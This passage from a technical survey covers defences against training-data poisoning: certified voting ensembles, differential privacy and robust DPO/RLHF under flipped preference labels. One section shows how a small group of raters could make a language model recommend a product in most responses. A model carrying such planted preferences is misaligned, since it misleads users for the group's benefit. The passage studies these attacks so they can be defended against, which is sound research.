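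| Dataset and type of change | Parts | Median certified size | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, insertions or deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| | 1,000 | None | 44.5% |
| GTSRB, insertions or deletions | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10, label changes only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| | 250 | 124 | 90.3% |
| | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
| GTSRB, label changes only | 50 | 25 | 97.1% |
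| | 100 | 50 | 96.8% |
| | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

The best general result on CIFAR-10 tolerates 9 insertions or deletions, which covers only four replaced images out of 50,000. With $m$ parts the certificate cannot exceed $m/2$, so a large certificate needs many parts, which leaves little data in each. With 250 parts, each classifier trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time, so the votes are spread across classes and the gaps between vote counts are small.

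The label-only results are far better because the images are assumed to be unaltered. The learner can therefore extract visual features from all of them without using labels, and each part's labels are used only to train a final classifier. The assignment to parts ignores the labels, so a false label affects only one vote. With 1,000 parts, the median certificate covers 0.8% of the labels at a clean accuracy of 89%. This version offers no guarantee against the planted signals discussed earlier, because someone who inserts a pattern into their own data also changes the inputs.

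### Later versions

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains more classifiers and uses each record in several of them. A changed record affects several votes, but the adversary cannot choose those votes freely. Some may already be for losing labels, so the worst case can be less severe than when the classifiers are trained on separate parts of the data.

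Analyzing the individual classifiers can also strengthen the guarantee. The standard certificate assumes that a single false label can change a classifier's vote to any other label. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels each vote change would take, and then find the fewest that could overturn the result. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2, and changing any vote takes at least 40 false labels. The standard certificate covers at most three false labels. But even a tie requires three changed votes, and therefore at least 120 false labels, so the prediction survives up to 119.

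On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 label changes with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that heavy partitioning may be unnecessary. But both results use the same strongly regularized base model, and both are well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi obtained with other classifiers and 1,000 parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use a more lenient measure, since they take the median over correctly classified images only. Their result for a single unpartitioned model is stronger evidence. It kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training data, while an ensemble of 1,000 parts can certify at most 500 under the standard rule. The calculations are exact for infinitely wide neural networks but only approximate for real ones.

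Partitioning reduces accuracy especially sharply when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which classifies the nodes of a network, splitting the labels into 100 parts reduced clean accuracy on one dataset to just over 20%. A modified method restored it to between 70% and 80%. When the adversary could alter both labels and links, the method could use only about ten parts, and it certified almost nothing against even one change.

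Some methods vote over random samples instead of fixed parts. Suppose each classifier trains on $s$ records drawn with replacement from the $N$ available, and a minority has replaced $k$ of them. Couple the clean and altered samples by drawing the same positions from both datasets. The samples differ only if they include a replaced record, so the total-variation distance between their distributions is at most

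$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^s.$$

No label's expected share of the vote can change by more than this, so the prediction cannot change if the winner's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice this amount. With $N=50{,}000$, $s=200$ and vote shares of 60% and 24%, as in the example above, the prediction stays the same under up to 49 replacements, compared with 22 for fixed parts. But nobody can train on every possible sample, so the learner has to estimate the shares, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi also report larger median certificates than a concurrent study obtained from random samples.

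Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend this idea by adding random noise to the sampled records and the test input. Noise helps when the adversary can move each record only a short distance, because the noisy versions of the original and altered records then overlap. Their certificates allow separate limits on the number of altered records, the size of the changes to inputs and labels, and any change to the test input. Rose and Oprea measure overlap with a family of divergences that includes total variation, so one procedure handles many combinations of limits and types of noise.

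### The lethal dose conjecture

Certificates might be small because the methods are poor or because larger ones are impossible. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs at least $n$ clean records to predict accurately on a given input, then no defence that trains on $N$ records can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones and still be accurate on that input.

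Intuitively, if one record in $n$ is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ records contains one poisoned record on average, so the learner can no longer count on getting the clean information it needs. Suppose two possible clean distributions call for different predictions and lie at total variation distance 0.01. The probability that a test on $n$ records accepts the first distribution can be at most $0.01n$ higher when the records come from the first than when they come from the second, so telling the two apart reliably takes on the order of 100 records. An adversary can make a sample from one look exactly like a sample from the other by replacing 1% of the records on average.

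Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few simple tasks. In one, the learner can already sort inputs into ten groups and only has to learn each group's name. This takes on the order of ten records, and poisoning about a tenth of the data defeats any defence. In another, the learner has to memorize a label for each of 1,000 unrelated inputs. This takes on the order of 1,000 records, and poisoning about 0.1% of the data defeats any defence. The second task resembles the earlier problem of rare inputs. If nothing else in the data helps to predict a rare input's label, no voting scheme can protect it from a minority that outnumbers the clean records for that input.

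If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is optimal up to a constant factor. With parts of size $n$ and a gap $g$ between the top two vote shares, the certificate is about $gN/(2n)$, which is of order $N/n$. In the example, $n=200$ and $g=0.36$, which again gives 45. The method is optimal only with the most data-efficient base learner, which nobody knows for real tasks, and the constant factor may matter a lot in practice. The large gains of Mohgaonkar and colleagues do not contradict the conjecture, because their adversary can change only labels.

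In practice, this suggests looking for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training the base classifiers on automatically varied copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the researchers could use twice as many parts. The certified size roughly doubled there at similar certified accuracy, and it more than tripled on GTSRB.

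### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. A randomized training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If $S$ is the set of models that give the planted label on a chosen input, the definition limits how much one contributor can raise the probability of that prediction.

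The limit for $k$ contributors can be found by changing their records one at a time. Each change multiplies the limit by $e^\varepsilon$, so with $\delta=0$ the factor for the whole group is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If the planted label has a probability of 1% after training on clean data and $\varepsilon=1$, one contributor can raise it to at most 2.7% and three to at most 20%. The limit for five is 148%, which rules out nothing. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit passes 100% at 47 contributors. A useful guarantee against 500 contributors, or 1% of a dataset of 50,000, would require an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.009.

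Private training can still hinder a group that is too large for this guarantee. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, repeated the planted-signal experiments of Hardt and colleagues with differentially private gradient descent. This method shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a limit $C$, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and then updates the model as usual. Shortening the gradients limits each member's influence on the model, and the noise obscures the direction of the group's combined gradient.

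They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, the résumés and bank-marketing records, with δ fixed at 0.00001 and three runs for each combination of group size and ε. On all four datasets, the group needed a larger share of the data for near-perfect success as ε fell from 15 to 1. The table gives test accuracy at each privacy level, with $C$ set to the median gradient length.

| Privacy level ε | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Résumés | Bank marketing |
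|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 86% | 100% | 96% | 82% |
| 15 | 61% | 97% | 86% | 82% |
| 5 | 57% | 97% | 86% | 82% |
| 2.5 | 49% | 96% | 86% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 47% | 95% | 86% | 82% |
| 1.25 | 46% | 95% | 86% | 81% |
| 1 | 44% | 95% | 86% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm cannot use privacy to prevent significant influence without making its own model uncompetitive. The CIFAR-10 results support this, but the strictest setting lowered accuracy by only five points on MNIST and two on the bank data. Part of the CIFAR-10 loss also comes from the choice of $C$, since a smaller $C$ raised accuracy from 44% to 57% at $\varepsilon=1$. The constant 86% on résumés is hard to interpret because every skill the model correctly leaves out raises the score, so a model that predicts hardly any skills could also score well.

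Their theorem gives a lower bound on the group's success that falls as the noise increases. A lower bound cannot show that privacy stops the group, since actual success may be much higher. The evidence that privacy protects against the group therefore comes from the experiments, which tested only particular signals, not every strategy a group might use.

### When the adversary knows the target

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) determine the best error rates a learner can achieve against an adversary who can alter a fraction α of the training sample after seeing both the sample and the case the learner must predict. These rates depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$ of the class of models.

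Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that if some model in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest achievable error is of order $d\alpha$. Without that assumption, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable excess error is of order $\sqrt{d\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $d=10$ and $\alpha=0.001$, these expressions are 0.01 and 0.1. The second is far above the $2\alpha$ limit on extra average loss because here the adversary can prepare a different manipulation for each case.

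Only a randomized learner can achieve the second rate. Suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner has to predict one more toss. No learner can have an error rate below 50%, even with clean data. Now suppose a deterministic learner predicts whichever result is in the majority. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so the adversary can nearly always choose the majority by altering about 1% of the tosses. The adversary knows the result of the next toss and gives the opposite result the majority, so the learner's error rate is about 98%.

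If the learner now predicts the majority among 101 tosses drawn at random, the draw includes about one altered toss on average. That toss matters only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time, so the error rate rises only from 50% to about 58%.

No learner can do much better than order $\sqrt\alpha$ on this problem. With $\alpha=0.01$, a learner that does well on clean data must nearly always predict tails when the probability of heads is 0.4 and heads when it is 0.6. Its probability of predicting heads rises from near 0 to near 1 over ten steps of 0.02, so at least one step raises it by nearly 0.1. If the true probability is in the middle of that step, the adversary can shift the data by 0.01 in whichever direction makes the learner more likely to mispredict the next toss.

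Partition and vote is deterministic, so the 98% error on a fair coin still applies to it. Its certificates remain valid because near-even labels usually produce a small vote gap, which shows that the prediction has little protection.

For general classes, the learner of Chornomaz and colleagues picks a model at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-tL}$, where $L$ is the model's average training error. Altering a fraction α of the records changes each $L$ by at most α, so each model's probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2t\alpha}$. Differential privacy uses the same mechanism, but this learner chooses $t$ to limit the effect of the whole minority at once. A larger $t$ favours accurate models more strongly but gives the minority more influence, and the best balance between these effects gives the $\sqrt{d\alpha}$ rate.

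The random choice does not have to be secret. The learner can draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and predict label 1 if the number is below that label's probability. Suppose the adversary can move this probability from 0.50 to 0.58. Even if the adversary sees the number in advance, it can change the prediction only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.58, which happens 8% of the time.

The theorem's constants are too large for direct use. The upper bound on excess error is $36\sqrt{d\alpha}\,\ln(e/(d\alpha))$, which falls below 1 only when $d\alpha$ is less than about four in a million. The matching lower bound is $\sqrt{d\alpha}/36$, so the theorem shows how the error grows with the size of the minority but does not predict the error of a particular system.

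## Language models trained on human preferences

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on human judgements of its responses. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, producing a record $(x,y^+,y^-)$ of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. These datasets are much smaller than pretraining collections, so each contributor has more influence.

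A reward model learns to give each response a score $s(x,y)$ that predicts these choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m=s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)$ is the difference between the two scores. Training minimizes the average of

$$\varphi(m)=\ln(1+e^{-m}).$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model π to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It minimizes the same loss φ but computes the margin from the language model's own probabilities:

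$$m=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

### How a minority of raters can shift the result

As with an ordinary classifier, raters in the majority can reverse a preference by switching sides if there are more of them than half the majority's lead. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, 11 of those 60 can reverse the preference by switching to B.

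A group can do more with a preference that nobody else's data contradict. Suppose its members always choose responses that recommend a certain product, and hardly any other comparison mentions that product. The reward model will learn to score the recommendation highly, just as a classifier learns a planted signal. RLHF then amplifies the error, because the best language model for a given reward model is

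$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A score advantage of 1 means that raters should prefer the recommendation only 73% of the time. But with $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies the odds of the recommendation by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model recommends the product in one in 10,000 responses and all other responses have equal scores, the trained model will recommend it in about 69% of responses.

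A planted signal harms an ordinary classifier only on rare inputs, but a language model trained on manipulated preferences produces the rare pattern itself, in reply to ordinary prompts. The $2\alpha$ limit on extra error does not protect against this, because it applies to the distribution of clean comparisons, and the trained model's responses come from a very different distribution.

### Total-variation sets around preference data

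Mandal and colleagues apply worst-case training to both stages of RLHF and to DPO. Let $P$ be the distribution of the recorded comparisons. The robust reward model solves

$$\min_s\ \max_{\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[\varphi\bigl(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Robust DPO is the same problem with the DPO margin. For policy optimization, the stage that trains the language model against the finished reward model $\hat s$, only the distribution of prompts can change:

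$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\hat s(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The training method is the mini-batch one described earlier. With least favourable weights $q_i$ for the pairs in a batch, the update of the reward model's parameters θ is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\varphi(m_i),$$

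where η is the step size. In a batch of 16, the size that each processor handled in the reward-model runs, a radius of 0.2 removes all weight from the three best-fitted pairs and a fifth of the weight from the next. The worst-fitted pair's share rises from 6% to 26%. At a radius of 0.4 it is 46%.

For policy optimization, the current language model writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and the prompts whose responses have the lowest penalized scores get more weight. The theory uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the model's probabilities. In the experiments, Mandal and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for language models, and multiplied its estimates of how good each response is by the prompt weights.

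Their theorem for reward models assumes that scores are linear in a fixed set of features. After about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, with batches of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs (up to a logarithmic factor), the worst-case loss should on average be within order ε of the best possible. The theorem for DPO has the same form. Both proofs rely on the lemma shown earlier to be false.

The theorem for policy optimization requires only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ updates, but its conditions cannot all hold when ε is small. It assumes that every prompt in a batch keeps a weight of at least $q_{\min}$, and it requires a batch size $n$ of at least order $1/(q_{\min}^2\varepsilon^4)$. The $n$ weights add up to 1, so $q_{\min}$ is at most $1/n$, and $n$ would have to be at least of order $n^2/\varepsilon^4$. A total-variation adversary also violates the assumption about weights, because it removes all weight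 from the best-served prompt once $r$ reaches $1/n$. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

The algorithm also covers fewer distributions than the objective, because its updates only reweight recorded pairs, each with its recorded label. In practice, the learner therefore uses a restricted ball. The full ball around $P$ also contains distributions with new prompts and distributions in which a share $r$ of the preferences is reversed. If a minority has flipped 10% of the labels, 81% of batches of 16 contain at least one flipped pair. Once the model has learned the true preferences, the worst-fitted pair in such a batch will usually be a flipped one, and it will receive the extra weight.

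### Results on familiar and shifted tasks

Mandal and colleagues used two open models, Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They trained the reward models and the DPO models on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, and ran PPO on 5,000. To test the models without shift, they used held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons. To test them under shift, they used HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench, which contain comparisons from other sources.

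Mandal and colleagues put most emphasis on the robust reward model's improvement in reasoning. With Gemma, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning tasks rose from 66.8% to 71.4% at a radius of 0.2, a gain of about 1.9 standard errors. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, a loss of about 3.5 standard errors, so the loss is better established than the gain. With Mistral, reasoning accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.6% at the same radius but fell to 66.0% at 0.1, and the overall average was lower than with ordinary training at every radius.

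The largest reported gain, 23.4 points on a set of mathematics problems, comes from a single run at a radius of 0.4. Over five runs at that radius, average reasoning accuracy was 52.1%, well below that of ordinary training. The two results are compatible if training succeeds in some runs and collapses in others. At a radius of 1.0, the benchmark average of 46.4% mentioned earlier has a standard error of 8.7 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs. A separately reported single run at that radius reached 73.4%. A learner who used such a radius would need to train several models and check each one.

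The table gives accuracy for the language models trained from Gemma.

| Radius | DPO, familiar | DPO, HHH-Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench | PPO, familiar | PPO, HHH-Alignment | PPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 66.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 68.9% | 61.9% | 59.8% | 68.1% | 61.6% |
| 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 67.1% | 59.6% |
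| 0.6 | 63.8% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% | 60.2% | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| 1.0 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 59.8% | 66.4% | 59.6% |

Robust DPO improved by up to 3.3 points on MT-Bench, but its gain on familiar data was about as large. Part of the benefit may simply be faster learning from pairs the model has not yet fitted. PPO's scores hardly changed. The formal guarantee explains little of these results, since prompts that never occur in the training data lie outside any restricted ball. The experiments left every training label as recorded, so they provide no evidence about manipulated preferences.

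### Other distances and other things that may change

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces two versions of DPO designed to be robust to shifts in the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) allows the records themselves to change, while Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO) changes their probabilities.

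The Wasserstein set can represent new prompts that are close to recorded ones. For example, "Is this rash dangerous?" might become "Should I worry about this rash?", which is only a short distance away. The set can also include reversed preferences, and the chosen distance determines how much each changed label counts toward the set's limit. But that limit applies to the average distance moved, so only a small share of prompts can change to an unrelated subject.

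The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for any distribution that produces outcomes the centre cannot, so KLDPO can represent some recorded comparisons becoming more common but not new comparisons being added. Its radius also bounds the total-variation distance, which is at most the square root of half the divergence, so a radius of 0.02 allows a shift of at most 0.1. The KLDPO adversary multiplies each recorded pair's weight by a factor proportional to $e^{\varphi(m)/\tau}$, so unlike a total-variation adversary, it never reduces a weight to zero. A larger radius means a smaller τ.

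Xu and colleagues prove that, for both versions, the error in the learned parameters shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ records if the logarithms of the model's probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalization. At this rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. In their largest experiments, they trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by a reward model, then tested them on different reward objectives. They report that WDPO and KLDPO consistently did better than ordinary DPO in these tests.

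DPO-PRO, another method from 2025, allows uncertainty only in the preference label. This covers raters who change their minds about recorded pairs and labels that were wrong from the start. Because the method doesn't guard against changes in the prompts people ask, it avoids the extra conservatism that doing so would require.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three sets, each defined by Wasserstein distance with its own radius. One covers the proportions of different groups in the data, one covers small movements of prompts in the model's internal representation, and one covers the labels. They treat all groups as equally far apart, and point out that the distance for the groups then equals total variation. For the labels, the only possible change is a flip, so the distance is the probability of a flip, which also equals total variation.

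This gives the label part a short exact formula. If the adversary flips a pair's label with probability $e$, the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\varphi(m)+e\,\varphi(-m)=\varphi(m)+e\,m,$$

because $\varphi(-m)-\varphi(m)=m$. With $e$ limited to a radius $r$, the worst case is $\varphi(m)+r\max(m,0)$. For $r$ below one half, this is smallest at $m=\ln((1-r)/r)$, where the model gives the recorded preference a probability of exactly $1-r$. Ordinary DPO keeps increasing the margin for ever, whereas the robust version stops at 90% confidence if $r=0.1$.

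The radius applies to each pair separately. If a minority completely reverses 5% of the pairs, the whole dataset moves by only 0.05 in total variation, but each reversed pair moves by 1. The clean labels therefore lie outside every label set with a radius below 1.

### Evidence from shifted preferences and prompts

Jian and Yang tested their method on comparisons built from short social-media texts about emotions. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, changed the criterion for a good response from mostly fear to mostly anger, and combined all three. The table shows accuracy averaged over these four settings. Wu and colleagues designed Dr.DPO, proposed in 2025, to withstand noise in preference data.

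| Method | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| WDPO | 84.0% | 86.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| TPO, label part only | 83.4% | 88.3% |
| TPO, all parts | 85.2% | 88.7% |

WDPO helped one model and hurt the other, so the advantage that Xu and colleagues found does not hold for every model. Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both models. TPO did best, but its parts did not always help most against the shifts they were designed for. When the criterion changed, Qwen reached 85.0% with the prompt part alone, 83.3% with the label part alone, and 82.9% with DPO.

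The shift in the test was also larger than the sets allowed. The six groups had shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% in training and equal shares in the test with a changed group mix, a total-variation distance of 0.32. The largest group radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2.

### Which pairs gain weight

Suppose one pair has a margin of 3, so the model fits the recorded preference well, and another has a margin of −3, perhaps because someone flipped its label. In ordinary DPO, each pair raises its own margin with a strength equal to the slope of the loss, $\sigma(-m)$. This is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second, so even ordinary DPO responds about 20 times as strongly to the badly fitted pair.

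KLDPO with $\tau=1$ multiplies these forces by $1+e^{-m}$, which raises the ratio from 20 to about 400. Total-variation training shifts weight in each batch from the best-fitted pairs to the worst-fitted one. WDPO has no explicit weights, but it penalizes losses that change quickly when a record changes, and the loss is steepest for badly fitted pairs.

The label part of TPO leaves the badly fitted pair's force at 0.95. With a radius of 0.1, it changes the well-fitted pair's force from 0.05 to −0.05, which lowers the margin. TPO therefore also gives badly fitted pairs more relative weight, although it does not increase any pair's force towards its recorded label. DPO-PRO also guards against the less favourable label, so it too discourages high confidence in well-fitted pairs.

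Dr.DPO works in the opposite direction. It multiplies each pair's weight by a power of $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. When the power is 1, both pairs pull with a force of 0.045, so the badly fitted pair loses its twentyfold advantage. This is a gradual form of discarding, and it may explain Dr.DPO's poor results under shift.

Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO (2024) assumes that labels flip at random with a known probability ε. It replaces the loss with

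$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(m)-\varepsilon\,\varphi(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

whose average over random flips equals the loss on the true label. The correction adds the same force, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to every pair. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the forces become 0.17 and 1.08, so the bad fit pulls about six times as hard as the good one, compared with 20 times in ordinary DPO.

### Evidence from flipped labels

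In a separate test, Jian and Yang swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% or 40% of the training pairs and measured accuracy on clean comparisons. They used the emotion data and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One attack targeted random pairs, and the other targeted the clearest cases, which were the pairs with the largest margins under the reward model that had generated the preferences.

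They switched off the group and prompt parts of TPO, so this is a test of total-variation sets around individual labels. Every method lost accuracy as the share of flipped pairs grew. Jian and Yang plot the accuracies without listing them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Random flips | rDPO was best. TPO was generally better than DPO and close to Dr.DPO. |
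| Largest margins, low rates | Dr.DPO did well. |
| Largest margins, high rates | TPO was better than DPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO. |

rDPO's success against random flips is unsurprising because its correction assumes exactly that kind of error. The comparison is less fair to rDPO at high flip rates, because Jian and Yang chose its ε from 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, so ε could not match the true rate when 25% or more of the labels were flipped. They also limited TPO's radius to 0.2. They chose every method's settings using a clean validation set, an advantage that a learner with manipulated data may not have.

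TPO's success against the margin attack is harder to explain. Its loss cannot correct the result of a comparison that many raters have judged. If honest raters all agree but 40% of the labels are flipped, ordinary DPO still favours the right response, with 60% confidence. TPO with a radius of 0.2 lowers this towards $0.6\times0.8=48\%$ but stops at 50%, so it favours neither response. Any gain in accuracy must come from different pairs influencing each other through the model's shared parameters.

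Jian and Yang suggest that the penalty on large margins prevents overconfidence. The reversal seen earlier with Just Train Twice may also help explain the result. When the attack flips only a few clear cases, the model learns the honest pattern and fits the flipped pairs badly, so Dr.DPO correctly discounts them. When it flips 40% of the pairs, all of them clear cases, the remaining honest pairs are less clear. The model may then learn the flipped pattern and fit honest pairs badly. If so, Dr.DPO discounts the wrong pairs, and TPO benefits from giving relatively more weight to badly fitted ones. Jian and Yang did not measure which pairs each model fitted, so this explanation is a conjecture.

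Both attacks were meant to lower average accuracy, and each changed at least a tenth of the data, so they provide no evidence about a group that uses far fewer comparisons to make a model favor one product.

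## The cost in accuracy on clean data

Differentially private training at its strictest setting halved accuracy on CIFAR-10, while total-variation training on human preferences slightly raised accuracy on familiar comparisons. The assumption that data may shift by a bounded total-variation distance does not on its own require a learner to lose any accuracy on clean data, so it does not explain this difference.

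### When robustness costs nothing

Under zero-one loss, a classifier's worst-case error over the full total-variation ball of radius $r$ is its clean error plus $r$, up to a maximum of 1. No classifier therefore has a lower worst-case error than the one with the lowest clean error.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a broader version for restricted balls, covering every distance of the form $\mathbb{E}_P[f(q/p)]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Total variation is the case $f(t)=|t-1|/2$. If a classifier's worst-case error is below 1, another classifier has a higher worst-case error exactly when its ordinary error is also higher.

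The proof starts from the fact that every misclassified record has the same loss. The adversary gains nothing by weighting two such records differently, and because $f$ is convex, averaging their weights never increases the distance. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, one for correctly classified records and one for misclassified ones, and the best pair depends only on the error rate. In practice, a learner who tunes regularization by worst-case error will therefore choose the same setting as one who tunes it by ordinary error.

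Training normally uses a surrogate loss. For common surrogates such as cross-entropy, Hu and colleagues prove in a second theorem that some minimizer of the worst-case loss still makes the predictions with the lowest clean error. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can choose any classifier. It also requires $f$ to be differentiable, so it does not cover total variation, for which $f(t) = |t-1|/2$.

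For two labels, a direct argument also covers total variation. If a classifier favours the less common label on some input, reversing its score there gives the smaller loss to the more common label. This cannot raise the maximum loss or, for any threshold τ, the average of $\max(\ell-\tau,0)$, so the worst case does not rise. Ties are still possible. If all cases have the same input and their labels split 60 to 40, a radius of 0.1 leads to a predicted probability of exactly one half, which makes the choice of label arbitrary.

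### When the model fits every record

A neural network with enough parameters can reach zero loss on every training record. An adversary confined to a restricted ball then cannot raise the loss, because every reweighting of the records also has zero loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* describes this problem for group DRO, which minimizes the largest average loss over a set of predefined groups. The networks fitted all the training groups perfectly but still failed on some of them at test time.

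*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the weights may not even affect which of the many perfect fits the learner finds. The paper covers any method that repeatedly weights the records and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, including most forms of DRO. Suppose the model is linear, the loss is squared error, and no input is a linear combination of the others. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to a point that does not depend on the weights.

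A case with two records and three parameters shows why. Let the inputs be $x_1=(1,0,1)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$, with targets 1 and 0, and start the parameters at zero. Every gradient step adds multiples of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the parameters always have the form $a x_1+b x_2$. A perfect fit requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=0$, which gives only $a=2/3$, $b=-1/3$. Weighting the records differently changes the path and speed of training but not the solution it converges to.

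Another theorem shows that the training loss goes to zero if the weights settle at positive values and the steps are small. Tail-average training does not meet the condition on the weights, because it gives no weight to well-fitted records. The first result still applies whenever such training brings the tail average to zero, because the mean loss is never larger than the tail average.

Zhai and colleagues extend the regression result to very wide neural networks. Regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to prevent a close fit. When the training loss stays below ε, the regularized model's predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin, again regardless of the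 training examples' weights. In a demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same linear model.

In this limit a robust learner loses no clean accuracy and gains no robustness. The limit requires very long training, and such wide networks may behave differently from those in use. Weights can matter a great deal in practice, as the poisoning experiments with Just Train Twice showed. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but they cite larger comparisons in which it brought no significant improvement. Zhai (2025) still holds, in the thesis *Contextures*, that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the distribution shifts.

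### What a graded loss costs

The model in the running example predicts a single constant and cannot fit every record, so making it robust reduces its accuracy on clean data. Suppose nobody has manipulated the data and the ones are genuine. With $r=0.1$, pessimistic training raises the clean loss from 0.09 to 0.10 and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.17 to 0.16. For any radius $r$ up to 0.4, it raises the clean loss and lowers the worst-case loss by the same amount, $r^2$.

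If the learner turns the constant into a label by thresholding at 0.5, both constants give everyone the label 0. The learner has therefore accepted a higher squared loss without changing any decision. The label is wrong for 10% of the clean data and for 20% of the data after the worst shift.

The price also has a general limit. Let $\theta_0$ be the model with the lowest clean loss and $\theta_r$ the pessimistic one, trained on clean data with a loss between 0 and 1. Writing $V_r$ for the worst-case loss,

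$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta_r)]\le V_r(\theta_r)\le V_r(\theta_0)\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta_0)]+r.$$

So a radius of 0.1 raises the clean loss by at most 0.1, apart from sampling error, and in the example it raises it by only 0.01. There is no such limit when the loss is unbounded.

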